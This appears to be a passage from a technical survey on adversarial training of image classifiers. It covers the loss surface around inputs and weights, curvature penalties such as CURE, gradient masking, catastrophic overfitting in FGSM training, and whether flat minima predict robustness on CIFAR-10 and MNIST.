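Cross-entropy causes another problem, because it barely changes once the network is confident. With ten classes and equal scores for the nine wrong ones, a lead of 4 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.15, and a lead of 6 gives 0.02. Large parts of a loss surface can therefore look flat. Yu and colleagues instead plot the lead, which keeps changing in these areas and is zero exactly at the decision boundary.

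### Two networks with similar clean accuracy

Yu and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Both used the same ResNet architecture and had about 90% clean accuracy. Under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, accuracy was 0.0% for the ordinarily trained network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one.

The ordinary and robust networks both had wide, flat minima when the weights were varied and the data kept fixed, with no obvious difference between them. When the input was varied instead, the ordinary network's loss had a deep, narrow valley around the image, while the robust network's valley was visibly wider and flatter.

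A pair of MNIST networks differed in a similar way. Around an image, the robust network's lead stayed high and nearly level out to a distance of 0.3, the budget used to train it, while the ordinary network's lead fell steeply. These plots support the idea that adversarial training widens the input valley to about the size of the budget. But they cover only a few images, and each pair has only one robust network, so they can't show what happens as the budget grows.

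### How slope and curvature limit the width

To explain the pictures, Yu and colleagues approximate the lead near an image by a quadratic function. Let t be the lead at the image, J the list of its slopes with respect to each input value, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. A perturbation δ changes the lead by about

J·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

If the size of this change stays below t for every permitted δ, the label cannot change. The size is at most

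Σ |Jᵢ| |δᵢ| + ½ Σ |λᵢ| yᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H, which measure how sharply the surface bends along a set of perpendicular axes, and yᵢ is the length of δ along axis i. Small slopes and small curvatures therefore allow a wide valley. Doubling the budget doubles the largest possible value of the first sum but quadruples that of the second, so curvature matters more at larger budgets.

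For 100 MNIST test images, the absolute values of the slopes added up to about 500 for the ordinary network and about 50 for the robust one. A similar sum for the second derivatives was 1.26 for the ordinary network and 0.53 for the robust one. In the robust network, 54.0% of the slopes were practically zero, compared with 1.1% in the ordinary one. This is consistent with the thresholds that robust networks learn to apply to input pixels.

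The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. At a budget of 0.3, the slope term alone is about 15 for the robust network, so the bound can guarantee a prediction only if the lead exceeds 15. Yet the network kept about 88% accuracy under attacks of that size. Yu and colleagues use the slopes and curvatures as an indicator of robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived bounds on the distance itself. In one dimension, let g be the slope of the loss at the image, ν its curvature, and c the rise in loss that would change the label. On a quadratic surface, the distance to the boundary is

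(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 when the surface is almost straight, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. The loss and the slope at the image are the same in all three cases, so curvature alone makes the valley narrower.

With many dimensions, the same formula gives a lower bound if g is the length of the gradient and ν is the largest eigenvalue. Replacing g with the part of the gradient that points along the most curved direction gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along that direction. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the gradient's average alignment with that direction was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, where 1 means perfect alignment and two random directions would give about 0.02. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the robust network, provided the loss is close to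 quadratic over the distance in question.

### Measuring curvature and penalising it

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured how adversarial training changes the curvature. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it for 20 more epochs on images attacked with DeepFool. Starting from a trained network separates the effect of the attacked images from other changes during training.

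For 100 random test images, they computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, before and after this extra training. They estimated the second derivatives by comparing gradients a short distance apart. This matters because many networks are piecewise linear functions of their input, so the exact second derivatives of their scores are zero at almost every point, even when the scores bend nearby.

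Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were very large and the rest were small. Afterwards the large ones had shrunk considerably. The same happened on SVHN. The decision boundaries also became flatter. Paiton and colleagues later found the same flattening with a more exact method.

A nearly linear loss also makes a network easy to test, because one gradient step already points towards the worst perturbation. Attacks of 4 levels on the two CIFAR-10 networks gave these accuracies:

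| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, a one-step test would have overstated robust accuracy by almost 38 points. Afterwards the overstatement was only about 4 points.

Lower curvature could be a by-product of robustness instead of its cause. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without any attacked images and penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds to the ordinary loss the term

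γ · ‖slope of L at (x + hz) − slope of L at x‖²

where z points in the direction of a single attack step, h is a short distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear between the two points, the slopes are equal and the penalty is zero. They applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally, then tested them with 20 steps of PGD at 8 levels. The figures for adversarial training are those reported by Mądry and colleagues.

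| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this, because 100 steps of PGD lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. These results are good evidence that lower curvature causes much of the robustness, although AutoAttack did not yet exist and might have lowered the figures further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap with adversarial training comes either from effects that a quadratic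 approximation misses or from poorly chosen settings.

A penalty of this kind has less effect further from the image. Yu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on the slopes of the lead and tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the scores. Its accuracy was 53.7% at 3 levels, 29.8% at 6 and 20.1% at 9, compared with 62.9%, 48.5% and 40.7% for an adversarially trained network. The penalised network therefore reached 85% of the other network's accuracy at 3 levels but only about half at 9. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the approximation, which holds only in a small neighbourhood. Training has to take account of the loss at larger distances to widen the valley that far.

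Later work uses curvature to prove robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines bounds for each layer into a bound on the curvature of the whole network. From this it derives a radius around an input within which the predicted label provably cannot change. It also proposes using the bound as a penalty during training.

### An illusory valley on MNIST

Shaeiri and colleagues plotted input loss surfaces along one random direction and one attack direction for networks trained at several large budgets. For most images, the surfaces were smooth at MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 and CIFAR-10 budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. The MNIST network trained at 0.5 had sudden jumps in its loss, which are a sign of gradient masking.

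This budget lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, but the network's measured accuracy fell only as the attack improved:

| Attack at a budget of 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as used in training, 25 steps of 0.05 | 80% |
| PGD with 1,000 steps of 0.01 | 30% |
| 2,000 steps along the gradient itself, not its sign | 14–20% |

The last attack multiplied the gradient by 50,000 at each step, which suggests that the slopes were extremely small. None of these changes made much difference to the network trained with a perturbation budget of 0.4, so its valleys are probably real.

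The 0.5 network had passed many standard checks. Its accuracy barely changed when Shaeiri and colleagues gave the training attack 2,000 steps or ten random restarts. Attacks built on other networks worked no better, and neither did a gradient-free attack with default settings. Accuracy fell steadily as the attack budget grew and reached zero when the budget was unlimited, as it should.

They also tried 100 million random perturbations per image, each moving every pixel up or down by the full budget. To turn a black-and-white digit grey, all the white pixels must move down and all the black ones up. That is one pattern out of 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, so a random search has essentially no chance of finding it. Setting every pixel to 0.5 would have exposed the problem. Photographs at 16/255 have no such simple test, so evidence of robustness has to come from a variety of strong attacks.

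The attack used for training was at fault. Shaeiri and colleagues trained the network again at a budget of 0.5, this time with 200 PGD steps of size 0.005. The final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under the attack used in training fell from 80% to 30%. The weaker attack now succeeded too. The first network had learned to resist a particular attack, and its low training loss was not evidence of low loss elsewhere in the perturbation ball. Shaeiri and colleagues believe that a sufficiently accurate attack would make it impossible to train a network at this budget.

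The reverse also happened at a budget of 0.4. Training with PGD from random weights stalled, while training with a single gradient step appeared to succeed but produced a network with masked gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The single-step attack in that experiment was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. At small budgets, training with FGSM works almost as well as with PGD, but at larger ones it often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness.

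In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Starting each attack from a random point extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

In one FGSM run at 8/255, the collapse came at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% within an epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the loss stopped being locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment between the two gradients fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means they were almost perpendicular.

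FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the ball. As the budget grows, the step gets longer and the linear approximation gets worse. A random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which makes the approximation more accurate. Cutting the FGSM step from 8 levels to 7 worked about as well. When training was stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with neither.

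The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a perturbation budget of 10/255 in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted the decision regions before and after the collapse. Afterward, a new boundary crossed the path of the FGSM step. A short step in the attack direction led to a wrong label, but a full step reached a region where the label was correct again. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that large steps can lower the loss near the edge of the ball while raising it inside. It also reports that images with large gradients are the most likely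 to set off the collapse.

This is an extreme case of the problem Ding and colleagues identified, where training lowers the loss at a distant point without moving a boundary that lies closer to the image. SSAT is meant to avoid this by testing shorter versions of the FGSM step and training on the shortest one that changes the predicted label.

Using more attack steps raises the budget at which training collapses, but doesn't prevent collapse altogether. Two-step PGD also failed at the higher budgets that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested, and the MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.5 had learned to defeat a 25-step attack. An attack that is accurate enough for training at 8/255 may be too crude at a much larger budget.

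### Why training does not recover

FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations because the loss is no longer locally linear, but this does not explain why the weights drift into such a state and stay there. Pan (2026) gives the most detailed recent account in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights.

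Most of the collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. After the collapse, the model lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

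Training was therefore unlikely to move the weights back. Once the FGSM step no longer raises the loss, the network is in effect training on clean images, which also explains the rise in clean accuracy. The result is gradient masking. An attack with three steps of 2 levels each left accuracy at 86%, even though 10-step PGD broke the network.

Pan's training loss may be less flat than a band of 7.5% on either side suggests. The training used strong label smoothing, which sets a target probability of only about 0.6 for the correct class. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below about 1.5, and giving every class the same probability produces a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, the band covers about a third of the range between those values. The large rise in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed also suggests that a collapse can lower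 the training loss considerably.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse differently, comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, and that the network learns to classify attacked images by this pattern.

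The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 16/255. One network, trained with FGSM from random starting points, finished with 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Adding a loss term based on the difference between each perturbation and the average perturbation for its class prevented this collapse in PGD accuracy. The resulting network had 73.3% clean accuracy and 34.0% under 10-step PGD, but only 14.8% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result still greatly overstated its robustness.

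*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead links the collapse to the model losing features that several classes share. Its measure of these features fell sharply when robust accuracy did, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

Pan's account is the most convincing explanation of why training fails to recover, because an intervention supports it. Resetting the weights to their average at a fixed epoch rescued a run that would otherwise have collapsed. In practice, Pan resets them whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Adding this rule to a stronger single-step method, which had collapsed in half of its runs, prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with averaged weights.

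Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift as well. All the runs used a budget of 8/255. For larger budgets, the evidence is better for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, which penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. It prevented the collapse even at 24/255 and 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM alone.

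## The shape of the loss around the trained weights

A larger training budget gives many images a wider region of low loss, but it doesn't necessarily leave the weights in a flat minimum. Liu and colleagues found that the minimum became sharper as they raised the budget from zero to 8/255. Other researchers have found that flatter minima are associated with better robustness. Both findings can be right, because Liu and colleagues compared networks trained at different budgets, while the others mostly compared networks trained at the same budget.

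### Second derivatives and the scale of the weights

The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so how fast the loss rises nearby depends on its second derivatives. The Hessian now has one row and one column for each weight instead of each input value, and each eigenvalue λ is again the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Moving the weights a distance a in that direction raises the loss by about ½λa². With λ = 10, a step of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss, and with λ = 1,000 it adds 5. Researchers usually report the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest, or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

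A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing its full Hessian is impractical. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalues without storing the matrix. It starts with a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, which turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations.

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation changes with the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) explains that researchers normally hold the attacked images fixed while they compute the Hessian, because tracking how the attack changes would take too much computation. Holding the images fixed tends to understate how fast the adversarial loss rises, since a new attack on the shifted weights could find images with a higher loss.

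A more serious problem is that the eigenvalues depend on how large the weights are. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves every output and every margin unchanged. But the output now responds 10 times as strongly to a change in b, so the curvature along b is 100 times as large.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) shows that rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without affecting robustness. Doubling the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Both changes are very close to a factor of four, which is what we would expect if rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged, since doubling the weights then makes the loss surface twice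 as wide and divides its curvature by 2². Across the paper's networks, the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

### Why weight gradients jump

Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For an ordinary smooth loss, two nearly identical settings of the weights have nearly identical gradients. Liu and colleagues proved that adversarial training loses this property. If L_ε is the adversarial loss at budget ε, then for any two settings θ₁ and θ₂

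‖gradient of L_ε at θ₁ − gradient of L_ε at θ₂‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A limits how fast the gradient changes when the weights move, and B limits how fast it changes when the input moves. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the term with A shrinks to zero, but 2εB stays. The worst perturbed image for θ₁ and the worst one for θ₂ both lie within ε of the original, so they can be up to 2ε apart however close the weights are.

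The paper's one-weight example uses the input x = 1, the weight θ and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). When θ is slightly above zero, the attacker raises the loss by increasing the input to 1 + ε, and the slope of the loss with respect to θ approaches (1 + ε)/2 as θ approaches zero. When θ is slightly below zero, the attacker decreases the input to 1 − ε, and the slope approaches (1 − ε)/2. The slope therefore jumps by ε at θ = 0.

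At a budget of 0.6, the slope of the loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at zero. At a budget of 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss rises on both sides of zero and the minimum is at the kink. The slope does not shrink as an optimiser approaches this minimum, so the optimiser tends to step over it.

From the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues derived a limit on how often training with a constant step size meets large gradients. In the long run, the probability of a gradient larger than γεB is below

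4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4)

for any γ of at least 2. Take a gradient of a fixed size equal to 10εB. The limit is 4.8%. If the budget doubles, the same gradient equals only 5 times the new εB, and the limit rises to 21%. An upper limit doesn't prove that large gradients occur, but the gradients in their CIFAR-10 runs did stay larger at larger budgets until the end of training. The proof assumes a smooth network, which rules out the common units that output zero for negative inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the gradients become more erratic with ε in those networks too.

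Feng and Paudice prove a more extreme result for linear classifiers. In ordinary training on separable data, gradient descent with a constant step size eventually stops increasing the loss. For adversarial training, they construct a dataset on which the loss rises infinitely many times, whatever the step size. The dataset has one example, with a single large feature and an enormous number of features smaller than the budget. The best weight for each tiny feature is zero, but the updates keep carrying these weights past zero, where the slope of the loss changes abruptly. The loss still tends to zero, so the kinks only delay training in this example.

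### Sharpness at budgets from 0 to 8/255

Liu and colleagues used power iteration to estimate the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget. A larger budget can also raise the loss everywhere, which would increase the curvature without changing the shape of the surface. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at randomly sampled weights, and the order across budgets stayed the same.

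They then looked for a link between the sharp directions and changes in the worst perturbation. They shifted the weights of a trained network by equal distances in opposite directions, attacked the training images at both settings, and compared the two sets of perturbations. Shifts in a random direction left robust error unchanged and the perturbations very similar. Shifts along the direction of greatest curvature raised robust error steeply and made the perturbations differ much more. The attack therefore changes most along the sharp directions, as the theory suggests. This is only an association, though, because a shift that changes the network a lot would be expected to change both its loss and the attacks on it.

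Liu and colleagues also tried to connect pairs of trained networks by paths through the space of weights. Two ordinarily trained networks usually have a path between them along which the loss stays low, but the path between two adversarially trained networks had to cross regions of higher adversarial loss.

These measurements are the most direct evidence that a larger budget sharpens the minimum, but they have two weaknesses. Dividing by the average loss corrects for the height of the surface but not for the size of the weights. If the networks trained at larger budgets ended up with smaller weights, part of the increase could be an effect of scale, like the fourfold changes Stutz and colleagues produced. The measurements also stop at 8/255, the standard budget on CIFAR-10. The trend plausibly continues to 16/255 or 32/255, since the bound on the gradient jump grows in proportion to ε, but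 these measurements don't test that.

### Flat minima among networks trained at one budget

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang (a different group from the Wu and colleagues who trained vision transformers) trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The trained network had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. They call this 41-point difference the robust generalisation gap. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy is below 10 points.

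To see whether the gap depends on flatness, they plotted the adversarial loss as the weights moved in a random direction. They scaled each part of the direction to match the size of the corresponding weights, which removes the effect of rescaling, and ran a new attack at every point. Earlier attempts, including the weight-space pictures of Yu and colleagues, reused attacks made for the unshifted network and so greatly underestimated the loss at the shifted weights.

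The surface was flat until epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked. The surface then became steadily sharper as the gap widened. The same happened with other architectures, other datasets and Euclidean attacks. When Wu and colleagues compared training methods, those with a flatter surface also had a smaller gap. Stopping plain adversarial training early gave the flattest surface but not the most robust network. Its small gap was of limited use because the network hadn't learned much, with robust accuracy of only about 60% even on the training images.

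Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tests whether flatness helps when training promotes it directly. The training problem becomes

min over weights w of max over v of the average adversarial loss at w + v

where v is a shift of the weights that raises the loss over a whole batch of images. In each layer, the shift may be at most a set fraction of the size of that layer's weights, 1% in the main comparison. A relative limit is necessary because an absolute one would mean something different after a rescaling. After computing the update at w + v, the trainer removes the shift. On three datasets and under both max-norm and Euclidean attacks, AWP raised robust test accuracy in every case.

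#### A measure that does not depend on scale

Stutz and colleagues quantify the same idea. They shift the weights at random, by up to half the size of the weights in each layer, and record how much the adversarial loss rises on average. They also search for the worst-case shift of at most 0.075% of the weights' size and record the rise it causes. A smaller rise in either measure means a flatter minimum. The table gives results for some of their ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and all but one of the networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

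| Training method | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Average rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Plain, trained at 9/255 | 88.9% | 39.1% | 1.33 | 5.84 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
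| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the networks, the average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, and the worst-case rise had a correlation of 0.54. Flatter networks tended to be more robust, but there were exceptions. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, produced the flattest network in the table by the average measure, but three others were more robust. Some smooth activation functions gave sharper minima than the plain network but slightly better robust accuracy.

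The correlation is also stronger for loss than for accuracy. When an overfitted network is confidently wrong about an attacked image, making it less confident lowers the loss without correcting the predicted label. Label smoothing, which reduces confidence, nearly halved the average rise in loss but added less than two percentage points of robust accuracy.

Much of the benefit of flatness seems to come from avoiding overfitting. In the table, AWP beats plain adversarial training by 8.5 points. When Stutz and colleagues stopped both at their best checkpoint, the gap shrank to one point (46.4% against 45.4%). Early stopping itself led to flatter minima. Training with extra unlabelled images kept a clear advantage, but the extra images also give the network more to learn from, so flatness is not the only possible explanation.

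### Different budgets and different models

In Liu and colleagues' series, the flattest network is the one trained with a budget of zero, which is ordinary training. Such a network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so when budgets differ, the flattest minimum can belong to the least robust network. Among networks trained at 8/255, however, the flatter ones usually do better on attacked test images. These findings are consistent because changing the budget changes the loss whose flatness is being compared. A flat minimum of the ordinary loss means that small changes to the weights do little harm on clean images, but it implies little about attacked ones.

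At a fixed budget, every network faces the same attacks, and flatness mainly indicates how well its robustness carries over from training images to new ones. A larger budget makes the problem harder and the gradients change more abruptly, so the best solution may be sharper than the best one at a smaller budget. Looking for the flattest solution at each budget could still be worthwhile.

Runs by Addepalli and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding the weight perturbation to TRADES raised robust accuracy by only 0.5 points at 8/255 but by about 6 points at 16/255, where it also lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Flattening the minimum may matter more when the budget is large, but the evidence is one pair of runs at each budget, and plain PGD training still gave higher robust accuracy at 16/255.

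The comparison by Stutz and colleagues includes one network trained with a larger budget, 9/255 instead of 8/255. Its minimum was slightly sharper by the average measure and slightly flatter by the worst-case one, but a difference of one colour level is probably too small to show a trend. Measuring scale-independent flatness on networks trained with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, with everything else unchanged, would be a much better test of whether Liu and colleagues' result depends on the size of the weights.

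### Sharpness with large training steps

Feng and Paudice also reached a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They studied gradient descent on the full dataset with a constant step size η. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In ordinary training of this kind, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature, is known to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value.

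The proof concerns a model with two adjustable numbers, x and y, whose output is xy and whose target is zero. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without an attacker, the loss is zero wherever x or y is zero. From the starting points the proof covers, gradient descent with step size η ends near x = 0, where the sharpness is y², with y² just below 2/η.

If an attacker can shift x by up to c, then at x = 0 they can change the output to cy, so the loss is no longer zero unless y is also zero. Training therefore has to shrink y. Once y is zero, the sharpness is (|x| + c)². Feng and Paudice prove that x ends up no larger than a constant times √η, so the final sharpness is at most of order η + c². With η = 0.01, ordinary training ends at a sharpness of nearly 200. With the same η and c = 0.1, η + c² is 0.02, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies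 it. The proof requires a sufficiently small step size and assumes that training never lands exactly on a kink.

Even in this model, introducing an attacker lowers the sharpness at first, but a larger budget doesn't keep flattening the minimum. The final sharpness is at least c², so doubling the budget quadruples this lower bound.

Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of small network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with max-norm budgets of 2/255 to 4/255. Sharpness rose at first, as in ordinary training, but then oscillated with a downward trend instead of staying near 2/η. Small random perturbations did not have this effect, so the changing images alone do not explain it.

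These networks became flatter than their ordinarily trained counterparts, whereas Liu and colleagues found adversarially trained networks to be sharper. The set-ups were very different: Feng and Paudice used squared error and the full dataset in every step, while Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy and small batches. Full-dataset training pushes the sharpness of the ordinary network up to the limit of 2/η, so it is an unusually sharp baseline. Small batches tend to find flatter minima, so the ordinary network in Liu and colleagues' comparison was probably much less sharp. Their measurements are more relevant to large-budget training as people usually do it, but Feng and Paudice's result shows that adversarial training does not always make networks sharper.

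### How confidence makes a minimum look flat

Does flatness in the weights at least protect a network against changes to its input? Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that it does so only close to the input. They start with the last layer, which multiplies a list of features φ by a weight matrix w to produce the class scores. For cross-entropy, their measure of sharpness at a single input has a simple formula:

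relative sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives class j. Multiplying by ‖w‖² compensates for the kind of rescaling that makes raw eigenvalues unreliable.

The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for one of them, it is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

When a network with two classes gives one of them a probability of 0.70, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42. At a probability of 0.99, the sum is about 0.02. If the weights and features have the same size in both cases, the loss is about 21 times as sharp at the less confident prediction. The formula does not include the correct label, so the loss is as sharp for a network that is 99% sure of the wrong answer as for one that is 99% sure of the right one.

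This suggests another reason why larger budgets might lead to sharper minima. A network trained against stronger attacks is usually less confident, which increases the middle factor even if nothing else changes. Walter and colleagues show that, in networks built from standard layers without attention, the curvature in earlier layers comes from the curvature at the output, so confidence affects the whole Hessian. Lower confidence can therefore explain at least some of the larger eigenvalues, even if the solution at a large budget is not fragile. It is unclear how much of the trend in Liu and colleagues' data this accounts for.

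Raising a network's confidence is also an easy way to flatten the loss without improving the network. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant s > 1 multiplies every score by s (ignoring any constant terms). Each image keeps its predicted label and its margin in input space, but the probabilities become more extreme. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 2, and ‖w‖ is 1. The factor ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is then 0.21. With s = 5, the lead is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, but the factor falls to about 0.002.

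Walter and colleagues did this to an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 0% to 93% as s went from 1 to 100. But the adversarial examples found at s = 1 also fooled every scaled version, so the flat loss surface had only masked the gradients. The same thing happened in Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose scores were too large for PGD to work.

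### Why flatness protects only a small neighbourhood

A linear layer cannot distinguish a change in its input from a suitable change in its weights. Walter and colleagues extend this observation to deep networks by applying it to the features that enter the last layer. Let K be the largest rate at which the features can change with the input, and r the smallest length of the feature list. An input perturbation of length δ then has the same effect on the scores as a relative change of at most Kδ/r in the last layer's weights. At a minimum, the loss therefore rises by no more than

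(K²δ² / 2r²) · relative sharpness + (K⁶δ³ / 24r³) · number of weights in the last layer

Making the minimum flatter reduces the term that contains relative sharpness but not the other term, which comes from third derivatives and grows with the cube of the distance. Even at zero sharpness, the bound limits the loss to a small rise only within a certain radius. Doubling K cuts this radius to a quarter, so controlling how the features respond to the input matters more than flattening the minimum further. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee, since it is far from tight.

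They found the same limit when they recorded the loss at every step of weak attacks on scaled versions of one network. With a large scale factor s, the loss stayed almost constant for some distance and then rose sharply. With a small s, it rose from the start. For example, suppose the correct class's unscaled lead falls steadily from 2 at the image to 0 at the boundary. Halfway there, the loss is 0.31 with s = 1 and 0.007 with s = 5, but at the boundary it is 0.69 in both cases. Increasing s extends the flat region around the image towards the boundary without moving the boundary. Among CIFAR-10 images, those with lower sharpness had wider flat regions, but not wide enough to prevent changes of label. The relation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

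In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation gave less than half the robustness gain of adversarial training. One possible reason is that flattening the loss surface around the weights can reduce the loss near an image, but large gains in robustness require the decision boundary to move farther from the image.

#### Flat regions with the wrong label

Flatness does not show that a prediction is correct, because attacked images can also end up in flat regions. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at each step of a PGD attack at 8/255 on four architectures. It usually rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. They call the flat area beyond the boundary the uncanny valley. The formula predicts this path. With two classes, the middle factor is largest when both have a probability of 0.5, and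 it shrinks again as the network becomes confident in the wrong answer.

Adversarial training moves the flat region, where the network misclassifies attacked images with high confidence, further from the original image. In *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), Walter, Adilova and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255. Under a 20-step attack of size 12/255, networks trained below 4/255 behaved much like ordinary ones, except that attacked images reached the flat region later. The delay was longer at 4/255 and 5/255. For networks trained above 5/255, attacked images stayed in sharp regions throughout. But under a 50-step attack of size 24/255, these networks also misclassified attacked images with high confidence, and the images reached flat regions.

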